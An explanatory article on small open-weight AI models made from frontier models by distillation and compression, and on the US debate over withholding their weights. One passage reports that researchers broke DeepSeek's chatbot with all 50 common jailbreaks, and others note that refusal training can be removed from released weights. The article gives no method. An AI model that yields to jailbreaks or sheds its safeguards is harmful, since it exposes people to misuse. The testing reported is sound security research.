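# Small Open-Weight Models Derived from Frontier AI: The National-Security Debate and the Arguments over Proliferation Control

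## What small open-weight models are and how they are made

A small open-weight model is an AI language model that anyone can download and run on ordinary hardware such as a laptop or, for the smallest models, a phone. Developers often make one from a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, either by training a small model to imitate it or by compressing it to use less memory. People like small models because they are cheap, work without a network connection and keep private data on the owner's machine. The same properties have made them a national-security question, most of all in the United States, because a developer can't monitor how people use a released model or take it back. Some officials, companies and researchers want governments to stop the most capable of these models from spreading abroad, while others think that publishing them makes a country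 safer and richer.

### Weights and access to them

A model's weights, also called its parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts billions of weights to improve those probabilities, and the finished weights are stored in a file. Helen Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a leading model's file is probably several terabytes. A small model's file is closer in size to a film.

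With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send text in and get text back through a website or an application programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and modify, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) use the term in *Beyond the Binary*. A model properly called "open source" must come with more, including the training code and an account of the training data. Very few developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of sixteen notable open releases includes the data recipe in the standard open-source definition, though a public consortium in Switzerland did publish weights, data and code together. The difference matters less for security than it might seem, because anyone can use or alter a model with the weights alone and needs the data only to rebuild it.

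### Distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the first route from large to small its name. They noticed that a network's wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of showing a garbage truck and a far tinier chance of showing a carrot, and those ratios reveal how the classifier generalizes. So they trained a small "student" network to match all the probabilities of a large "teacher". To make the tiny ones count, they divided the teacher's raw scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

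$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A higher $T$ gives a flatter probability distribution. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large teacher network made 67 errors and a smaller network trained on its own made 146. Training the smaller network to also match the teacher's softened probabilities reduced its errors to 74.

Then they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias value, the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. These are toy networks, so the result is limited evidence, but it suggests that leaving a subject out of the training examples may not be enough to keep a student from learning it.

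With language models, the simplest version of distillation uses only the teacher's text. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, saves the replies and trains the student to predict them. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the teacher's reply, $y_n$ for its $n$th token, $y_{<n}$ for the tokens before it, and $p_S$ for the student's probabilities. The loss, the quantity that training tries to shrink, is

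$$L_{\text{text}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_T}\Big[\sum_n \log p_S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})\Big]$$

The loss measures how improbable each token the teacher wrote is under the student model, averaged over many prompts and replies. Computing it requires only the teacher's replies, so a customer of a hosted model can also train a student this way, with or without permission. Doing so without permission is the "unauthorized distillation" at issue in the dispute with Chinese developers.

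A developer that can read the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ gets a richer signal. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, write the usual loss as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, averaged over the $L_y$ tokens of each text:

$$L_{\text{prob}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac{1}{L_y}\sum_{n=1}^{L_y}\sum_{v} p_T(v\mid x,y_{<n})\,\log\frac{p_T(v\mid x,y_{<n})}{p_S(v\mid x,y_{<n})}\Big]$$

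Here $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The inner sum is then about 0.085 (with natural logarithms), and it reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The student therefore learns how the teacher rated every alternative, whereas the teacher's text would show only the token it picked. In practice developers approximate this sum. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes open-weight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, the student matches the teacher on 256 sampled entries per token, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000.

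Both of these losses train the student on text it did not write. This is a weakness because the student has to continue its own text once it is in use, and an early mistake can lead to contexts its training never covered. On-policy distillation fixes this by having the student generate the text and the teacher score every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your own moves.

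In the basic version of their on-policy method, Agarwal and colleagues kept the same divergence and changed only whose text it ran over. They also tested other divergences, among them the same measure with student and teacher swapped, and found that the best choice seemed to depend on the task. By 2026 the swapped order had become the default, in what *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives as the standard objective:

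$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_S}\Big[\sum_n D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)\Big]$$

The text now comes from the student ($y\sim p_S$), and the student's distribution comes first in the divergence. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that the older "forward" order penalizes the student for giving low probability to any token the teacher rates as likely, so a small model spreads its probability too thinly across many tokens. The "reverse" order penalizes the student for producing tokens the teacher rates as unlikely, so it can learn to produce one of the teacher's good answers well without covering the others.

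On-policy distillation appears to save a lot of chip time. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Chinese developer Qwen for an 8-billion-parameter model on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model initially scored 55.0%. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns only from whether its final answer was right, raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of chip time. On-policy distillation raised it from the same starting point to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. Thinking Machines sells the training service it used for its own replication, and part of its cost comparison is extrapolated, but Qwen's figures also show a large saving.

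Small models derive from frontier models to varying degrees, because distillation does not transfer everything from teacher to student. Thinking Machines notes earlier work in which student models picked up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. Toner told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace stages of training but cannot copy an entire model.

### Pruning and quantization

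Compression makes a finished model smaller. One method, pruning, deletes parts of the model. Engineers estimate how much the output would change without individual weights, or whole neurons or layers, and remove those that affect it least. They then train the remaining model for a while to recover lost performance, often with the original model as teacher. Removing whole neurons or layers is often more useful than removing scattered weights, which saves little memory or computation unless the chip and software can skip the deleted weights.

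Quantization keeps every weight but stores each one less precisely. Reducing a weight from 16 bits to 4 cuts the number of values it can take from 65,536 to 16. Common formats limit the rounding error by dividing the weights into small blocks, often of 32, and giving each block its own scale. After rounding the Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind also used distillation, training each compressed model for about 5,000 more steps to match the probabilities of its unrounded version.

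The memory a model needs for its weights follows from a short sum:

$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters}\times\text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

For 30 billion parameters at 16 bits this gives 60 billion bytes, or 60 GB. At 4 bits it gives 15 GB.

| Machine | Typical memory | 16 bits (60 GB) | 4 bits (15 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | 12 GB | no | no |
| Ordinary laptop | 16 to 32 GB | no | only near the top of the range |
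| Top-end laptop | 64 to 128 GB | yes, though tight at 64 GB | yes |
| Server with eight 80 GB AI chips | 640 GB | yes | yes, about forty copies |

The phone figure comes from the market-research firm TrendForce, which puts mid-range phones at 8 GB of memory and entry-level ones at about 4 GB, according to I-Connect007's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production*. The operating system and other apps use some of that memory. If half of a 12 GB phone's memory is free, it can hold about 12 billion parameters at 4 bits each. A memory shortage has led most phone makers to keep their flagships at last year's capacity, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025*. If larger models reach phones soon, coarser rounding of the weights is a likelier cause than added memory. At 2 bits, the 30-billion-parameter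 model would take 7.5 GB, and the phone versions of the newer Gemma 4 already mix 2-bit and 4-bit weights, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

Multiplying a model's parameter count by its nominal bits per weight gives a minimum file size. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* lists two "approximately 4-bit" versions of Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model of 29.6 billion parameters released in August 2026, at 16.8 and 19.7 GB. Those sizes work out to nearly 5 and nearly 6 bits per weight, excluding the separate image encoder. Rounding the weights this much reduces accuracy surprisingly little. By Meta's own measurements across 15 benchmarks, the smaller file loses 1.0% of the original's accuracy and the larger one 0.2%.

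A running model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. For about 32,000 tokens, Google DeepMind lists an extra 18.7 GB for the largest Gemma 3 model, which is more than its 4-bit weights take up, and only 1.1 GB for the largest Gemma 4. Independent measurements of memory use are higher than the developers' figures. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) reports that a 4-bit Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters took up 15.6 GB on disk and peaked at 30.6 GB in use, while Google DeepMind's figures suggest about 16.5 GB. The software that runs the model probably accounts for much of the difference. A claim that a model fits on a particular device is therefore weak evidence until someone has run it there.

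### What a developer can still control

A company that hosts a model can require users to have accounts and close those accounts, filter inputs and outputs, keep logs and search them for misuse, and switch the model off for everyone. A government can order the company to do any of these. None of these measures works perfectly, and Toner describes the leading companies' success against misuse as mixed, but the company can fix a failure as soon as the next day.

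All four disappear when the model runs on a machine that the user owns. The user needs no account and keeps the logs, and the developer cannot switch the model off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that filters outside the model are trivial to disable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats a release of weights as irreversible because copies are easy to make, work offline and never expire. A developer can take down its download page or publish a safer version, but existing copies of the old file will still work.

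Weaker controls remain. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. The developer can also attach licence terms, though Özcan and colleagues doubt that these restrain determined users, citing allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the licence. The state can still prosecute misuse.

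The size of an open-weight model affects whether a company can oversee its use. A model too big for a home computer usually runs on rented servers, and the company that rents them out can still check accounts, keep logs and cut a customer off. A model that runs on a laptop needs no such company, and neither does a handheld-capable model, which runs at usable speed in the memory of a current phone.

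### Marginal risk and proliferation control

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of an open model as the extent to which it raises the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or existing technology, such as web search, already allow. To estimate it, an analyst names a specific threat, assesses the risk and the defences that exist without the model, shows how much risk the release adds, considers how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had not made this comparison. They judged the marginal risk low in some areas, including automated searches for software flaws. They also expected it to change as models and defences did, so their early 2024 findings do not settle how much risk the models of 2026 add.

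The comparison also misses cumulative risk. If a release passes whenever it is only slightly riskier than the one before, every release can pass while the total risk climbs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 5% raise it by 63% together.

Proliferation control, a term from weapons policy, means measures to stop or slow the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors. In AI, it covers withholding model weights, guarding them against theft, licensing their export and restricting who may use a hosted model. Whether such a measure is justified depends partly on marginal risk. Withholding a model's weights may delay the capability's spread by months or years if no equally capable model is available, but achieves very little if one has already been widely downloaded.

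### Small, derived, and published by whom

People arguing about these models often conflate three questions, one of which is whether the model is small. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion parameters and would need 800 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, more than the eight-chip server in the table has. By contrast, Mozilla describes a model that runs on East African farmers' phones and diagnoses disease in cassava leaves without a network connection. A rule covering every model that fits on a phone would apply to the cassava model but not to Muse Glimmer.

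Not every small open-weight model derives from a frontier model. Muse Glimmer does, according to Meta, which says it used Muse Spark as the teacher. Meta offers Muse Spark only through its API, as Raschka notes in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*. Google's Gemini Flash models also learned from larger models, but Google hosts them and keeps every control that hosting gives. The student in Thinking Machines' experiments was distilled from other open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so it had no frontier model as its direct teacher. A model's teacher is much harder to establish than its file size because the weights contain no record of where they came from.

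The last question is whether the model was released by an American company, a Chinese one, or a public body like the Swiss consortium. The publisher's nationality helps a government judge whom it can regulate and whom its citizens may come to depend on. It doesn't determine what the model can do, and a ban on Chinese models would leave a dangerous American one available.

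## OpenAI's phone-sized option and the case for keeping such models at home

The decision to publish a model's weights matters more than anything a developer can do afterwards. OpenAI has considered releasing a small model at least twice. In 2022 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to release one partly to hold back competitors, and in 2025 he asked the public how small the next one should be.

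### The 2022 email

On October 1, 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Sam Altman wrote to OpenAI's board that he would like to build and release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. He wanted to do this soon, "before Stability or someone else does", referring to Stability AI, a start-up that published its models. He thought a release would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about language models, reproduced the passage after it came out in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026).

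GPT-3 came out in 2020, and outside developers could use it only through an API. Its 175 billion parameters would have taken up about 88 GB even at 4 bits per weight, so a version for home computers had to be a much smaller model of similar ability. OpenAI also had a better model by then. Helen Toner, then a board member, said in her deposition that the board had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 that summer (Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). Altman was therefore offering to give away a level of ability that OpenAI had already passed, but that a start-up without a model like GPT-4 might have hoped to sell.

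Text messages from the same year, which Heath also quotes, show that OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how aggressively to pursue open source. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, worried that they were treating it as a "side show" and not going far enough to hurt Stability. Mira Murati, who ran the technical side, wanted to get OpenAI's technology to as many people as possible, and she too mentioned keeping the lead and reducing competition. But she objected to rushing out a release within weeks, no matter what, because Stability was about to publish a similar model.

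Altman doesn't mention misuse in the passage. It is one paragraph from what he called extensive discussions, and it became public through a hostile lawsuit, so it doesn't prove that nobody at OpenAI raised the subject. It is still good evidence that Altman saw an open release as a way to compete.

### The 2025 poll

OpenAI did not release the model Altman had described. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman all but announces return to open source* (2025), the company largely stopped publishing models after GPT-4, apart from smaller projects such as its speech recognizer Whisper, and Altman cited security as the reason. His public position changed at the end of January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1. Answering questions on Reddit, Altman wrote that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history"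 and needed a different open-source strategy, though not everyone at the company agreed. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, said OpenAI was considering releasing more of its past models.

On February 18 Altman asked users of X whether it would be more useful for OpenAI's next open-source project to be an "o3-mini level model", which would be fairly small but still need GPUs (the chips that run most AI models), or "the best phone-sized model we can do". OpenAI had released o3-mini less than three weeks earlier as a cheap, fast model for mathematics, science and coding. With just over twelve hours of voting left, the o3-mini option was ahead.

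The Decoder read the poll as an admission that a completely closed approach could not last against such fast competition, and saw little sign of a return to OpenAI's founding principles. It added that an open release might help security researchers understand what reasoning models do. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI teases a model even smaller than the o3-mini* treated the poll as a hint about a new product.

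Altman's answer on Reddit two weeks earlier had drawn sharper comment. In *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called it "catastrophically bad" because advocates of open models would endlessly quote it against a company that could never openly release its best work. In *Fortune*, Kahn's *DeepSeek has tilted the balance towards open source AI* (2025) raised the question of whether Altman would take reckless risks to make his company popular with developers. The magazine published Goldman's *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (2025) on April 1.

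In August 2025, after running safety tests on the weights, OpenAI published two open-weight models. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, was close to the first option. Kellogg (2025), who had long preferred o3-mini, called the new model "basically equivalent" and ran it on his laptop. The chart he shared gives gpt-oss-20b 98.7% on the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 86.5% for o3-mini. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, gpt-oss-20b scored lower, with 71.5% compared with 77.0%. Tools may explain part of its lead in mathematics. The chart is labeled "with tools", but its o3-mini score for the 2024 problems, 87.3%, is exactly the one OpenAI had announced in January, apparently without them.

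At 4 bits per parameter, a 20-billion-parameter model needs about 10 GB of memory, which just fits on a 16 GB laptop but not on a phone with 6 GB free. So the option that Altman described as needing GPUs ended up running on laptops. No hosting company is involved there, so the model is as hard to supervise as the phone model would have been.

### The argument for withholding

People use "domestic control" of AI in two senses. One is that any open model the whole world uses should be American, a view that Futurism's *For Altman's Eyes Only* quoted during the alarm over DeepSeek. The other is nearly the reverse, and holds that a country should keep the weights of capable models to itself, including models small enough for a phone. Set out in steps, this second argument runs as follows:

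1. A handheld-capable model needs no data centre, so controls on AI chips and rules for hosting companies do not reach the people who use it.
2. Anyone can copy the file in minutes, and nobody can recall it.
3. The file carries ability that a company at home paid to develop.
4. Foreign rivals and criminals gain the most from it, because they could not have built it themselves.
5. Therefore the developer should not publish the weights.

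Different people have defended different parts of this case, usually with larger systems in mind. People at OpenAI have discussed the subject since the company began. In November 2015 Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Two months later Musk forwarded a message from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who called open-sourcing AI "actually very dangerous". Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He warned that openness might help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe system. A model that runs on a phone raises almost the opposite worry, since its user needs very little hardware.

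The exhibits also contain early versions of steps 3 and 4. In July 2017 Musk warned colleagues that China "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, made a similar point about a commercial rival. He wrote that OpenAI's open research might be helping Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at scale. Kahn writes that by 2025 people in AI policy were discussing secure weights as critical both to keeping the American lead over countries such as China and to keeping dangerous tools away from rogue actors.

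Mowshowitz accepts step 5 only for OpenAI's leading models. He argues that opening those would severely harm national security and that the US government would probably stop the company if it tried. He thinks publishing some past models is clearly good for OpenAI and the world. On that view, whether to open a model depends more on the age of its abilities than on its size.

Steps 1 to 4 are not enough to establish step 5. The cassava-disease model on East African farmers' phones needs no data centre, and anyone can copy it. If an American company had paid for it, step 3 would also hold, and the people who gained most would still be those who could not have built it. Yet nobody would conclude that its maker should have kept it secret. The argument also needs the claim that the model's abilities are dangerous enough, or hard enough to get elsewhere, that spreading them would do more harm than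 good. Meta adopted a criterion of this kind in February 2025, when it said it might withhold models it judged "high-risk" or "critical-risk" for cyber, chemical or biological attacks.

### How well the steps hold up

Step 1 is true of a single copy. After DeepSeek's success with fewer advanced chips, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, defended American export controls by arguing that a country still needs powerful chips to develop leading models and to run them. A single user doesn't need powerful chips to run a model that fits on a phone. Anyone who wants to run thousands of copies at once, perhaps for a large fraud, still does, because that takes rented servers or a great many devices. Chip controls also still affect anyone who wants to train a better model.

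Small models are much faster to download than frontier models. A 12-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter is a 6 GB file, which takes eight minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. A 3 TB frontier model would take almost three days on the same connection. Small files are also easier to steal, so a company that withholds a small model still has to guard it.

Phone models are especially hard to withhold because people want them to run on the phone itself. If a company builds a model into an app, the file is on every customer's device even if the company never publishes the weights, and a skilled person may be able to extract it. To withhold the model strictly, the company would have to keep it off phones altogether, giving up the main reason for making it.

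Step 3 is partly right. A frontier-derived model does carry part of the ability that someone paid a great deal to develop. But that money is already spent, and the danger of publishing the model depends on how much time or money it saves a rival, not on what Americans paid for it. In Karpathy's example the saving could have been large, because Google had the computers to apply a new idea at a scale OpenAI could not match. A rival that downloads a phone-sized model gets a finished tool, but probably learns much less about how to build a frontier one.

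Step 4 lumps together groups in very different positions. Criminal gangs, small businesses and schools can't train a language model, so they gain from any capable one that is free. Foreign AI companies can often build their own. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Epoch AI's *o3-mini* puts that model at 141, second among the 91 models the group was tracking at the time of release. DeepSeek's open-weight model, published eleven days earlier, scores 139. DeepSeek reached roughly the same level without o3-mini's weights, though it might have learned something from them.

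In his 2022 email, Altman assumes that a release hurts rivals. That can be true even if the release also helps others, because a start-up that hopes to sell a GPT-3-class model loses when people can get one free, while an organization that only wants to use one gains. A foreign developer may both lose and gain.

### Whether the smallest models are the least dangerous

The missing claim about danger is hardest to defend for phone-sized models. Altman's wording implied this, because one option in his poll was a model on par with a recent one he named, while the other was only the best model that would fit on a phone. A rule against publishing models that can run on phones, with no rule for larger ones, would have blocked the weaker option.

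OpenAI's tests of o3-mini give some idea of how far this objection goes. OpenAI built the model to be smaller and cheaper than its main reasoning models, though it was not phone-sized. Mowshowitz reviewed the results in its system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model. On agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps by itself, o3-mini scored 27% and o1 scored 36%. o3-mini also failed entirely on a test that used OpenAI's own code changes. OpenAI said that o3-mini lacked o1's general knowledge outside areas such as coding.

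On other tests, o3-mini did better than o1. With tools, it scored 61% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, compared with 48% for o1. To Mowshowitz, it also seemed substantially better than o1 at long-form questions about biological risk, although it still scored 0% on coming up with ideas in that field. He found nothing in the report worrying on its own.

A small model can therefore be weaker overall and still match or beat a larger one at a particular task, which may be the one that matters for security. Its user can also strengthen it by connecting tools. When o3-mini could run Python code, its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 9.2% to 32%. The company that hosts a model decides which tools to connect to it, but someone who has downloaded the weights can connect any tool. Mowshowitz also argues that if two models have about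 the same abilities, "the same thing cheaper and faster is less safe".

This is enough to reject the general claim that small models are safe, but it does not show that the best phone-sized model of February 2025 would have been dangerous. The case for withholding a model needs more evidence when the model is smaller, and that evidence has to be recent because phone-sized models keep getting more capable.

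### Foreign equivalents and releases abroad

Withholding a small model that has a worrying ability achieves little if people can already download an equivalent made elsewhere. Epoch AI's figures partly support this objection. Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, scores 150 on the index (with a range of 147 to 156), level with GPT-5 Pro, a closed OpenAI model from 2025. But GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 161, and its range of 158 to 170 lies entirely above the Chinese model's. An American company that published a model's weights that summer would therefore have added little to the general ability anyone could download if the model matched GPT-5 Pro, but a good deal if it matched GPT-5.5 Pro.

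The index is an imperfect guide here because it measures general ability and does not account for size. R1 nearly matched o3-mini, but it is far too large for a phone or an ordinary laptop. A phone-sized American model of the same ability would have offered something R1 did not to someone who wanted to work offline and out of sight of any hosting company. A fair estimate of marginal risk compares a small release with other small models on the specific ability that causes concern.

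The foreign-equivalents objection also causes a problem when developers apply it to their own plans. Altman urged the board to act in 2022 because Stability or someone else would soon publish a similar model. If every developer reasons this way, each planned release becomes a reason for the next, and the risks accumulate. Murati's complaint about rushing applies whether or not the competitor goes ahead, because a company in a hurry has less time to test a release it cannot undo.

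Withholding weights in one country also does not bind developers in another. Kahn took DeepSeek's success as a sign that it is difficult to keep competing nations from gaining abilities at or near the frontier. Supporters of withholding can reply that a delay is still useful, especially where foreign developers would otherwise build on American weights. That is reasonable, but the advantage is short-lived. o3-mini ranked second when it came out and has since fallen to 124th of the 240 models that Epoch AI tracks.

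Americans may turn to foreign models in the meantime. Kahn relays a Bloomberg report that US military personnel had been downloading DeepSeek's code to their workstations, apparently since the autumn of 2024, without raising alarms. Defense Department employees also connected to the company's service in China for at least two days before the department began limiting access. Around the same time, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Cisco tested DeepSeek's chatbot with 50 common jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and all of them worked. A determined criminal can also strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model, but without a domestic model, a business that just wants a working product could end up relying on a less secure foreign one.

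A company that withholds a model's weights can still give people access by hosting it. In its public reply to Musk, OpenAI cited the hundreds of millions of people who use the free version of its service as evidence that it shares its technology widely. But hosting doesn't help people without a reliable connection, or a clinic that won't send patient records to someone else's servers. If American developers don't publish a suitable open-weight model, those users can use a foreign one or go without.

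## What models that fit on a phone or laptop can do

The case for withholding a small model depends on what it can do, and that has changed quickly since Altman's poll. Developers test these models mostly on mathematics, science questions and programming because answers are easy to mark. The security argument is about fraud, cyber attacks and weapons, and there is much less evidence of what the models can do in those areas.

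### DeepSeek's distilled models of January 2025

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models trained to imitate it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families to reproduce 800,000 sample answers generated by R1. This is the simplest form of distillation. DeepSeek expected that adding reinforcement learning would make the models substantially better, but left it out to show what distillation could do by itself.

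The table gives scores reported by DeepSeek, in per cent, and file sizes calculated at 4 bits per parameter. AIME tests mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests science, and LiveCodeBench tests contest programming.

| Model | File at 4 bits | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion (Qwen) | 0.75 GB | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion (Qwen) | 3.5 GB | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
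| Student, 8 billion (Llama) | 4 GB | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, 14 billion (Qwen) | 7 GB | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion (Qwen) | 16 GB | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 70 billion (Llama) | 35 GB | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1, the teacher, 671 billion | 336 GB | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | hosted only | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | hosted only | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |

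The smallest student, a file of less than 1 GB, got three times GPT-4o's score in mathematics. DeepSeek thought it remarkable that such a small model could beat the best closed ones. It beat them only in mathematics and in one rating of contest programming, and only when compared with models that answer without first working through the problem at length. OpenAI's o1, which does work through problems first, had already scored 79% on the same mathematics problems. The smallest student scored 34% on the science questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

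The 7-billion-parameter student matters more for the security debate. Its weights fit on a high-end phone, and it roughly matched a then eight-month-old version of GPT-4o in science, did slightly better in programming and did far better in mathematics. Increasing the students' size beyond 14 billion parameters raised their scores by only a few points.

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. The model scored 47% on AIME, compared with 73% for the distilled model of the same size. A strong teacher therefore helped a great deal in making a small model in early 2025, which supports the claim that distilled models have abilities someone else paid to develop. But R1's weights were public, so anyone with enough hardware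 could have used the same teacher.

In May 2025 DeepSeek released an 8-billion-parameter student of an updated R1. Epoch AI lists this student at 61% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 49% for the 8-billion-parameter student from January and 62% for the January student four times larger. Some of the improvement probably came from starting with a newer Qwen model.

### A 27-billion-parameter model on an iPhone

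A much larger model became available for phones in 2026. PrismML, a company founded by Caltech researchers, compressed Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B from about 54 GB to 3.9 GB and released it as an open-weight model called Bonsai 27B. An iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets a single app use only about 6 GB for weights and working memory together, according to The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*.

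PrismML shrank Bonsai by rounding its weights very coarsely. Each weight can take only two values in the phone version and three in the 5.9 GB laptop version, compared with sixteen in a 4-bit format. The phone file averages about 1.2 bits per weight, whereas a competing "2-bit" version of the same Qwen model actually averages 2.8.

Across 15 benchmarks, the original model averaged 85.0, the laptop version 80.5 and the phone version 76.1, so the compressed versions kept about 95% and 90% of the original's performance. A conventionally compressed version averaged only 72.7 despite taking up 9.4 GB, so the method looks like an advance on ordinary rounding. Still, keeping 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because the phone version fell about 24 points short of a perfect score on average, compared with 15 for the original.

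The losses were also uneven. PrismML describes mathematics and coding as "virtually unaffected". The phone version lost the most in understanding images, following instructions and using tools as an agent. All of these figures come from PrismML, which has a commercial interest in the technology. Its chief executive, Babak Hassibi, says Apple and other companies are testing the models. If any of them publish their findings, those could provide an outside check.

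A model that fits on a phone can still be slow. The phone version of Bonsai generates about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max and uses 1% of the battery for every 672 tokens. That is fine for a short message, but reasoning models get their best scores by writing out long chains of reasoning. On a set of 2024 contest problems, the full R1 averaged 8,793 tokens per problem. At Bonsai's speed, one such problem would take 13 minutes and 13% of the battery, and the chip slows slightly after about five minutes.

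Bonsai complicates any plan to control phone-sized models as a class, because Alibaba released the original as a 54 GB model and an American start-up then compressed it to run on a phone. At the same rate of compression, Meta's Muse Glimmer would shrink to a little over 4 GB. A developer deciding whether to publish a model therefore has to consider how far others will be able to compress it later.

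Google released the open-weight Gemma 4 family in April 2026. The phone versions use a mix of 2-bit and 4-bit weights, which is far less drastic than PrismML's rounding. PrismML plans to work on Gemma next, and at Bonsai's rate the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 would take up about 4.5 GB. It is harder to say how Gemma 4 compares with the frontier, because Epoch AI's table lists the 31-billion-parameter version without a capabilities score. Epoch AI gives scores only to models with enough public benchmark results.

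### How far each kind of model trails the frontier

People who argue about open models often quote a capability lag of a few months, meaning the time open-weight models take to match a frontier model. That figure describes the largest open-weight models. Epoch AI has measured it with its general index, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured it for cyber attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The lags for models that fit on smaller machines are different, and the evidence for them is older.

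| Kind of open-weight model | Months behind the frontier | Basis | Evidence runs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest available | 4, or 6 on a stricter test | General index, Epoch AI | May 2026 |
| Largest available | 4 to 7 | Cyber tasks only, AISI | July 2026 |
| Fits on one gaming GPU | 6 to 12 | Four general measures, Epoch AI | August 2025 |
| Fits on a phone | Roughly 8 to 12 | One model, calculated from Epoch AI's table | May 2025 |

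Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) credits the four-month figure to Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, they took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly ahead of it. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of those recalculations. This test is generous, and the average lag grows to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the older frontier model's.

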